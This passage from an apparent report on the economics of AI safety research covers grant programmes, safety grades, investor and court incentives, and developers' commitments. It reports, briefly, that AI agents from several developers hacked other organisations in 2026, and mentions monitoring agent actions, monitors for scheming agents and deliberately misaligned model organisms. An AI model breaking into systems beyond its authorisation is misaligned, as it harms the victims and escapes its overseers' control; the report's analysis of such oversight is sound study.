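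On this basis they expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design, multi-agent safety and model organisms of misalignment. Public goods theory suggests some likely reasons. Safety by design might require a company to replace the methods behind its current products, with no return for years. Accidents involving several companies' AI systems would hurt many firms, so a company that prevented them would gain only part of the benefit. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by deceiving people. Nobody would buy one, and news of it might alarm customers.

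Delaney and colleagues left the control of untrusted AIs off this list, although they had found no papers about it. In hindsight, this looks like a good decision. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions it analysed. A company that gives agents this much work has an immediate reason to learn how to control them, whether or not it publishes the research.

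The same development may have made their prediction about multi-agent safety out of date. When thousands of agents work together inside one company, the company would suffer much of the harm if they interacted badly. It still has less reason to study how its agents might interact with outsiders' agents. The gap in safety by design seems more likely to last, because running more agents does little to bring forward its benefits.

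### Comparing developers in the US, China and Europe

The best comparison for developers outside the United States is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from safety tests to whistleblower protection. They used public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies assessed completed.

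Seven independent experts then graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The existential safety area covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, and includes the companies' published safety research.

| Developer | Region | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
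|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Europe | F | 0.33 | F | F |

American developers got the three highest scores, but location explains only part of the difference. xAI scored below two Chinese companies, and there was no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, according to the report. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Microsoft was not graded.

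The Chinese grades are particularly hard to interpret. None of the three companies had published a full safety framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It gave the experts a summary of that regulation so they wouldn't judge every company by American and European disclosure practices. The report credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and says Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between its Qwen team and a separate security team, but neither fact shows how much the companies spend.

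A secretive company can get a low grade even if it does good work in private. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The experts could also weight the indicators however they liked. Some indicators reward cooperation with the institute or agreement with a particular policy. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

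The grades are therefore better evidence of how openly and carefully companies behave than of how much safety research they fund. Only one indicator directly tracks the research a company publishes, and one other tracks its support for outside researchers. Raising a company's existential safety grade from F to C would raise its overall score by only a third of a point. A company could also improve its grade by publishing a framework or a whistleblowing policy without spending more on research.

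## Industry money for outside researchers and its terms

Developers keep their safety budgets private, but they announce many of their grants to outside researchers. The announcements usually make clear who pays and who chooses the projects, but are often vaguer about what the researchers may publish.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a fund of just over £15 million, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI, Microsoft and four others joined in February 2026 and took the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total. The institute didn't announce amounts for Microsoft or Anthropic. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR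 (2025), a Canadian research organisation that also backs the fund.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. One group of economists, led from Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also test whether it speeds up training and improves models, so a developer might find a commercial use for it.

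The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how the fund chooses projects:

1. Applicants send a short proposal. The institute judges its relevance, feasibility and originality, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team is likely to deliver.
2. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute.
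3. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full application.
4. Each of the fund's backers may also score it by its own criteria before the final decision.

The fourth step gives companies a possible way to influence which projects get money.

Recipients own whatever they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and may pass that licence on to others. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide any restrictions on publishing case by case, depending on the type of project and the source of the money. A university with an ordinary grant would generally follow standard reporting rules. A start-up that took venture capital would give the investor a stake and might have to keep commercially sensitive results private. A professor can therefore probably publish freely, but should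 get this in writing before starting.

The UK AI Security Institute planned a second round of grants for summer 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. One possible reason is that the fund lost some of the people who ran it. Researchers from the institute's alignment team, including its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, are among the founders of Resolution, a non-profit set up in June 2026. A lack of applicants can hardly be the reason. The fund had more than a dozen backers, but this evidently didn't guarantee that it would keep making grants.

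### What OpenAI gets for £5.6 million

OpenAI had already conceded that developers have no special advantage in much theoretical research. Its second reason for paying outsiders was that today's main alignment methods might stop working as AI advances, which would make it especially important to have other people working on unrelated ideas. The grant is in this sense cheap insurance against OpenAI's own teams having chosen the wrong methods.

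OpenAI's £5.6 million probably paid for research that would not have happened if the company had tried to free-ride on the other backers. At the average grant, that sum funds about 12 projects. OpenAI can also expect goodwill from a government with power over its business. British ministers announced the contribution at an AI summit in India and publicly thanked the company. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If he is right, successful alignment research could also increase OpenAI's sales.

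OpenAI said its funding would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and would only let the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. The timing makes this believable, because OpenAI announced the grant on 19 February, as Business Today reported, five months after the deadline for first proposals and one day before the government announced the 60 awards.

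The guidance that lets each backer score applications dates from 2025, before OpenAI joined, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's assurance. But the assurance covered only OpenAI's own part in one round, and the other companies remained free to use their own criteria. There is no sign that Anthropic or AWS used this freedom to keep out an unwelcome project, though outsiders would find it hard to tell because unsuccessful first-stage applicants received no individual feedback.

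### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay for research through the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded in 2023. The forum puts the fund at more than $10 million (*AI Safety Fund*), including money from the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who co-founded Skype.

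The Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organisations that shared more than $5 million in grants. The forum received over 100 proposals for this round. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people handle cyber security work with and without AI.

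Developers can use much of this work directly. They need tests for dangerous capabilities, and a test that outsiders design is more convincing than one a developer designs for itself. Each company also pays only part of the cost. The fund concentrates on tools its members can use soon, so it is close to what we would expect if they were acting out of self-interest. The Alignment Project supports more theoretical work, which might not help anyone for years.

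The fund has become less independent since it started. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* emphasised that Meridian did so independently. After Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing, the forum, an industry body, took over. It now manages grants to organisations that test its own members' models. It may do this fairly, but it has a conflict of interest that Meridian didn't have.

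The fund also shows little sign of growth. At the end of 2025 the forum still put it at over $10 million, although its members had since become much richer. The forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", which probably leaves little room for exploratory research.

### Fellowships, credits and data

OpenAI used to run its own grant programme. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for outside research on the problem its Superalignment team was working on. The grants offered the company new ideas and a way to meet promising researchers before its rivals did.

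Recruitment is an even clearer benefit of Anthropic's fellowships. Fellows receive a stipend and a research budget, and spend several months on a safety project with Anthropic's researchers as mentors. The company can watch them work before deciding whether to offer them a job, and learns much more about them than it would from an interview. Fellows get training that few universities could provide. The drawback for the public is that some of the people best able to check Anthropic's work may end up working for it.

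In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models. If, hypothetically, a dollar's worth of Tinker cost the company 40 cents to supply, a $50,000 grant would cost it $20,000. The researcher also learns to use a product that their next employer might pay for.

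Bad answers to the research questions Thinking Machines suggests would be awkward for a company that gives its models away. It wants researchers to estimate how much harm a released model could do in the worst case, and how quickly an attacker could train away its safeguards. It also asks whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems more than its ability to attack them. The company still needs the answers, because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

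In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, study how people use Claude. Outside researchers couldn't buy this access. According to Anthropic (2026), each group chose its own questions and applied them to about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, and plans to look at how much they speed up research.

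The researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and Anthropic gave them the resulting categories and percentages. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, which protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check Claude's answers against the originals if it misread a question. The groups first tested their questions on a public set of conversations. That set contained more casual and creative use than Claude's ordinary traffic, so some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

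Anthropic gained research questions it says it wouldn't have thought of, and a second opinion on its own economic research, which overlapped with METR's project. It also gained credibility, because people are more likely to believe a finding about Claude from Stanford than the same finding from Anthropic. The work was slow and expensive by the company's standards, and Anthropic hasn't decided how far to expand the programme.

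The table compares the programmes that were active in 2025 or 2026.

| Programme | What it gives | Who pays | Who chooses | What recipients may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, usually £50,000 to £1 million per project | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | UK AI Security Institute, though each backer may also score applications | Restrictions decided case by case |
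| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | Meridian Institute at first, then the Frontier Model Forum | No terms in the grant announcements |
| Anthropic fellowships | Stipend, research budget and mentors | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fellows aim to produce a public paper |
| Anthropic data pilot | Results from about 250,000 conversations per group | Anthropic | Anthropic | Any findings, after a limited review |
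| Thinking Machines grants | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines | Unclear |

### How well the terms protect researchers

The Alignment Project gives companies less control over which projects are chosen, because a public body runs the selection and no single company provides most of the money. Anthropic's data pilot better protects researchers' freedom to publish. Its contracts allow them to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company, and limit Anthropic's review to user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse Claude.

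Even within those limits, a company could call an embarrassing figure confidential or dispute a study's accuracy for months. In the pilot, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got round its safeguards. It says this affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and that it told the researchers what it had changed and why. Telling them is useful because they can at least report that something is missing.

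Anthropic also chose the three groups. A researcher who hopes to be invited to the next round has a reason to soften criticism of the company, whatever the contract allows. A stronger arrangement would combine the two programmes' terms, with an outside body choosing the researchers and a contract letting them publish after a short review on a few stated grounds. Someone other than the company would also need to settle disputes about those grounds.

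The timing of payments can also affect independence. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. This protects the funders' money, but a small institute could have trouble paying salaries if a funder delayed a payment, so it may hesitate to annoy a funder. Universities can survive a late payment more easily.

### Small sums for large companies

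At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million. Anthropic's annual revenue of about $35 billion works out at roughly $4 million an hour:

$36 million ÷ $4 million per hour = 9 hours

The contributions of every government, company and philanthropy in the fund add up to nine hours of Anthropic's revenue, or 0.1% of its annual revenue. The AI Safety Fund equals two and a half hours. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is also small relative to its revenue. Even if OpenAI earned only a tenth as much as Anthropic, it would take in that amount in less than a day.

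Revenue overstates what a developer can afford to give, because it may spend everything it earns and more. The companies also do their own research, which almost certainly costs far more than these grants. Even so, a leading developer could probably afford to give outside researchers ten times as much.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would gain by doing so. If a serious incident would cost OpenAI $10 billion, its grant would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 0.075 percentage points in a single year. That reduction seems small enough for 12 decent research projects to achieve, although theory that takes ten years to be useful might not achieve it. But OpenAI would get most of the same protection if Google or the British government paid for the projects instead. One would expect companies that value the research and hope others will pay for most of it to make small contributions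 to a shared fund.

### Philanthropy gives more

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a large increase in philanthropic grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and helping people enter the field, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly ten times the size of the Alignment Project.

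Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, 21 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. It went to Resolution, the non-profit that Irving and his colleagues had just founded. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution plans to pay well above academic salaries, though it can't match the shares that developers offer their staff.

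Charities now appear large enough to replace corporate grants to outside researchers, though supporters of corporate funding have argued otherwise. But charities still can't provide access to developers' strongest models or private data, so Anthropic's pilot may be harder to replace than a cash grant many times its cost.

Philanthropic money has already paid for scrutiny of an AI developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood is funded by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, which recently recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years, so it didn't need OpenAI's grants to stay open. Redwood still has a tie to OpenAI, because its chief executive advises the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps to fund. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field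 this small.

Relying on one philanthropic funder is also risky. Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder for now, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. Its typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This lets good projects start quickly, but it also lets a few people's opinions shape much of the field.

### Gifts that depend on share prices

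Much of the future funding for safety research may come from shareholders in AI companies. Some founders and employees plan to give their shares, or the proceeds from selling them, to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owned about a quarter of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. Each $100 billion increase in OpenAI's value would add about $25 billion to the foundation's assets on paper.

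A stock-market listing makes it much easier to turn shares into grants. Before a listing, employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale or allows a private buyer. Afterwards they can sell on the public market, though often only after waiting several months. Anthropic and OpenAI were still only planning to list in early September 2026, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both listings went ahead.

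Berger's figure is a projection and covers every cause. If, for illustration, 2% went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, or about 22 times the size of the Alignment Project. Anthropic's plan to list its shares has affected safety research before any of this money has arrived. Coefficient Giving is expanding the organisations it funds, partly so they will be ready to use new donations, and Resolution hopes to raise money from other funders later. If the listings disappoint, some of these organisations may have hired more people than they can keep.

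An employee who donates shares can support a group that criticises the employer, and the company has no say. The OpenAI Foundation is less independent because it has to consider what is good for OpenAI when it decides which research to fund. Both kinds of funding depend on the price of AI shares. Stan goes further and calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees give a charitable fund $1 billion in Anthropic shares, and the fund promises safety groups $100 million a year for five years. If the shares lose 80% of their value before the fund sells any, it has $200 million left, enough for only two years of grants. How much this would harm safety depends on why the price fell. If AI had stopped improving, the world might need less safety research. But if a disaster had frightened investors, the fund would run short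 of money just when the public most needed independent experts to explain what had gone wrong.

The fund could avoid this by selling the shares at once and investing the proceeds in something else. It would miss any further rise in the price, but its grants would no longer depend on the companies its grantees study. The OpenAI Foundation would need much longer to do the same, because selling a quarter of OpenAI quickly would push the price down.

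## Whether customers, investors and courts reward safety

The self-interest case for funding safety research depends on careful developers earning more, or losing less, than careless ones. Customers could pay more for safer models, investors could value careful developers more highly, and courts could make careless developers pay for the harm they cause. Whether they do is hard to test because Anthropic, the developer best known for safety, also makes some of the most capable models, so either quality could explain its success.

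### What customers pay for

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic emphasises safety to business customers, but its reputation for safety can't easily explain when its sales took off. Anthropic has presented itself as the safety company since 2021, while its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* attributes the growth mainly to demand for its models, particularly Claude Code, a programming tool.

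The third quarter of 2026 is more informative, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had to admit in July that their AI had hacked other organisations. OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's into three organisations that it didn't name (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter, judging by the figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market article, but by only 47% in the third. According to an anonymous source cited by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it released GPT-6 Astra and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. thezvi also thinks that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI that quarter, which he blames on the practical quality of Anthropic's models and concerns about data retention.

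Customers do not seem to have punished the hacking heavily. If they had, OpenAI should have suffered at least as much as Anthropic, but it seems to have gained sales because it had an impressive new model and had cut some of its prices. Its sales might have grown even faster without the incident, so customers may still have cared a little.

Customers have a stronger reason to care about data security, because a leak would hurt them directly. Data security can conflict with other kinds of safety. A developer that keeps conversations for longer can search them more thoroughly for signs of misuse, but a law firm may want the developer to delete them at once.

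Consumers don't seem to be more demanding than businesses. Meta's AI agent, Muse, reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its launch in September, according to The New Republic, although Meta had disclosed a month earlier that Muse had hacked a company during a test. In March the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported on whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused, and the only one that tried to dissuade the users. Some parents and employers presumably value this, but the test doesn't show that anybody chose Claude because of it.

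A few large customers might have more influence. The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. A customer that can take away a billion dollars or more could insist on safety work, though probably the kind that protects the customer itself. SpaceX also owns xAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index, so it is unlikely to demand much work on catastrophic risk.

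Some customers want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But customers remain free to choose a more permissive supplier.

A choice experiment would give better evidence than sales figures. Researchers could show hospital managers several imaginary contracts that differ in price, accuracy, data protection and the developer's spending on catastrophic risk. The managers' choices would show how much they would pay for each feature. They might pay an extra $100,000 a year for better data protection and $1,000 for research on preventing biological attacks. Even managers who care about biological attacks might pay so little for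 the research, because one hospital would get only a tiny part of the benefit. But if 1,000 hospitals made the same choices, they would provide $100 million a year for data protection and only $1 million for the research.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's in September 2026, and the company filed a public version on 26 October. The table compares what journalists reported about each version.

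| | September draft | Public filing of 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 261 pages in the main body | 335 pages |
| Risks to investors | About 80 pages | 93 pages |
| Benefits of safety work | Returns unclear, but Anthropic believes the market will reward it | Developers "must invest in safety and alignment" to spread AI responsibly |
| Costs of safety work | "Resource-intensive", and competes with chips and staff for limited funds | Could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors |

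The draft contained no safety budget, and neither Boston 25 News nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports one in the public version.

The draft's optimistic statement concerned only "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems", which customers want for their own sake. Customers could reward those qualities and still pay nothing for research on rare disasters. Anthropic also said in the draft that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni). If so, a safety project that delays a release costs the company revenue immediately, whereas any reward for it will come later and may be small.

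Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what executives expect, because investors may sue a company that leaves out a risk. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly include a long list of risks. But Anthropic's list was much longer than SpaceX's, which ran to 38 pages. Anthropic's lawyers may have been unusually cautious, or the company may see more dangers.

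Anthropic also warned that a serious accident involving any advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. The same risk underlies the argument that a developer should help its rivals avoid accidents, and Anthropic has now described it in a document for which it is legally responsible. However, Anthropic presented it as a risk to its business, not as a reason to pay for rivals' safety research. Anthropic still raised record sums a few months after the hacking incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta, so an accident would apparently have to be considerably worse before investors turned against the whole industry.

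Thezvi concluded from the public filing that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. If he is right about the tone, Anthropic's executives probably expected investors to dislike expensive precautions.

### Anthropic's share price

Before the listing, investors seemed to respond more to financial news than to warnings about safety. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers in early October thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. The draft, with its 80 pages of risks, had already circulated among investors by then. Prospective buyers lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

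Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless sold them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. Demand was evidently strong enough to outweigh any discount for the public purpose.

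The shares then moved so much that it is hard to attribute any one change to safety.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Price in the offering |
| 19 November | $97.17 at close | First day, after opening at $111.50 |
| 24 November | $81.91 at close | Wider fall in technology shares |
| 25 November | $73.85 at lowest | Lowest price so far |
| 27 November | $91.88 at close | Up 11% in a day |
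| 30 November | $106.45 at close | Anthropic announces a delay for safety |
| 3 December | $121.04 at close | Record close |

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose 15.9% that day (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), adding about $190 billion to the company's value. If a hundredth of that gain was a reward for the delay, the delay was worth $1.9 billion to shareholders.

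Economists use event studies to isolate the effect of news like this. They estimate how the share price would have moved without the news, usually from the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual change. On 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% and the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so a simple event study would leave a rise of about 14.4 percentage points unexplained by the market. But Anthropic's shares had already risen 11% on the previous trading day, before the company had announced any delay.

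There are also at least three competing explanations. Anthropic was joining a share index at the close of trading that day, so the many funds that copy the index had to buy its shares. Investors were speculating that November's sales had been unexpectedly good. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Experts dismissed some of these claims, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because the AI seemed more powerful, rather than safer.

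The shares opened at $96.71, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, so about two-thirds of the day's rise came after the opening. Investors usually respond to news published before trading starts as soon as the market opens, while index funds tend to buy near the close. Some investors might have needed a few hours to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, but the part of the rise plausibly due to the delay is probably nearer 5% than 15%.

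Even if the announcement caused that 5%, investors may not have been rewarding safety for its own sake. Amodei also called for a law to slow the whole industry, which could protect Anthropic from rivals trying to catch up. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was confident of its lead. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated summary, listed the delay as bad news for the shares. The firmest conclusion is that a costly and well-publicised safety measure didn't cause an obvious fall in the share price, which is useful evidence against the claim that shareholders will always punish a developer for slowing down.

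Shareholders have little power to stop such measures. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the founders can't ignore the share price altogether, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If it needed another $50 billion, it would have to sell about 600 million new shares at $83 but only 470 million at $106, so the higher price would leave existing owners with more of the company.

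### Why incidents rarely show up in share prices

We can learn little from the incidents of 2026 about how shareholders respond to unsafe AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they disclosed their incidents in July. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion a few months later, so private investors hadn't abandoned it. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did have publicly traded shares, but they earn most of their money from advertising.

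Researchers using an event study would struggle to detect the effect on companies of that size. If a hypothetical company worth $4 trillion lost $5 billion because of an incident, its shares should fall by 0.125%. If they typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, that fall would be too small to detect from one incident. Researchers would have to average nearly 600 similar incidents for the expected fall to be twice the typical error in their estimate.

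Larger falls in share price can also have more than one cause. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Microsoft had announced an AI search engine the day before, so investors may have worried more about Google falling behind than about false information.

Share prices are an even worse guide to the value of preventing extinction. Thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. So would shares in a brewery. If a reckless developer raised the risk of extinction from 1% to 2%, the expected value of its shares and the brewery's would both fall by about 1%. An investor would be no safer after swapping the developer's shares for the brewery's, so the developer's share price needn't fall relative to other companies'.

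Very large funds have a better reason to care about safety, because they own part of almost everything. A fund with $10 trillion in shares could justify spending up to $1 billion to cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, assuming extinction would wipe out the whole portfolio. But each fund would be tempted to free-ride on the others. At Anthropic, a fund would also have to persuade the founders, since it couldn't outvote them.

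### What courts have cost developers

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who never had a chance to choose a safer product. Several families have sued over chatbots that they say contributed to a death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, without disclosing the terms.

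OpenAI has faced similar claims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits against the company followed in California that November, some over delusions and mental breakdowns.

Settlements are often secret, so outsiders can't compare their full cost with a developer's revenue. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI paid $20 million to one family, that would equal about three and a half hours of revenue at $50 billion a year. A thousand such payments would cost $20 billion, or 40% of its annual revenue. How strongly lawsuits deter a large developer therefore depends mostly on how many people can sue successfully. A small chatbot company might not survive even a few cases.

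Fast growth can quickly make a penalty small relative to a company's revenue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a larger settlement over a different kind of harm, $1.5 billion to end a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. This was about a third of its revenue that year, which the Los Angeles Times puts at nearly $4.6 billion, but only about 4% of its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. A developer that expects to grow this fast might rationally accept a later lawsuit in return for an advantage now.

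Lawsuits give developers the most reason to protect users whose injuries a court can trace to one product. A chatbot's records may show exactly what it told a suicidal teenager, so developers have a financial reason to study how chatbots should respond to people in crisis. It would be much harder to prove that one developer's model had helped a terrorist who also used textbooks and two other models. Damages from the worst disasters could exceed what a developer or its insurers could pay, as Anthropic warned investors.

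The threat of a lawsuit can even discourage research. If a developer's researchers find that its chatbot harms some teenagers and the company releases it anyway, the families' lawyers can use the study as evidence that the company knew about the harm. An executive who worries about this may prefer not to commission the study. Whether the law encourages safety research therefore depends partly on whether courts treat failing to investigate a risk as seriously as ignoring a known one.

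### Does responsible business pay in general?

Economists have studied corporate social responsibility, such as pollution control, charitable giving and treatment of workers, for much longer than they have studied AI safety. *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) combined 251 estimates of the relationship between companies' social and financial performance. The average correlation was 0.13, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Squaring that gives 0.017, so social performance would account for less than 2% of the variation in financial performance, even if the whole relationship were causal.

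Higher profits probably explain some of the generosity. A company that has a good year can afford to give more to charity, so researchers will find that generous companies are profitable even if generosity earns them nothing. Good managers might also be better at both making money and avoiding scandals. Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem. Anthropic can pay for a good deal of safety research because Claude sells well, so comparing it with a poorer developer would make safety research look more profitable than it is. A better study would look at what happened after something unrelated to profits, such as a new law, forced some companies to spend more.

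Margolis and colleagues found that financial performance was more strongly related to charitable giving, environmental performance and publicly known misdeeds than to corporate policies and transparency. If AI is similar, a developer will lose more from a scandal than it will gain from publishing a safety framework. It would then have a reason to prevent visible accidents, but also to keep its mistakes secret.

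The evidence that developers are rewarded for safety work is strongest for work that makes a product more reliable or protects customers' data, because customers benefit from it and can leave if the developer neglects it. Courts also give developers some incentive to prevent injuries to identifiable users, though nobody outside the companies knows how large it is. Investors may tolerate a delay for safety at a developer they already expect to succeed. But there is no good evidence that any of these groups rewards developers enough for them to fund the research on catastrophic risks that the public would want.

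## What developers did when safety conflicted with competition

A developer may be cautious even if customers, investors and courts do little to reward it, because its leaders may see dangers that those groups ignore. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training and held back finished models. But both companies had written policies that let them do less for safety if their rivals did less.

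### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards a model needs once it has "High" or "Critical" capability in a dangerous area, such as building biological weapons. One clause deals with a rival that releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

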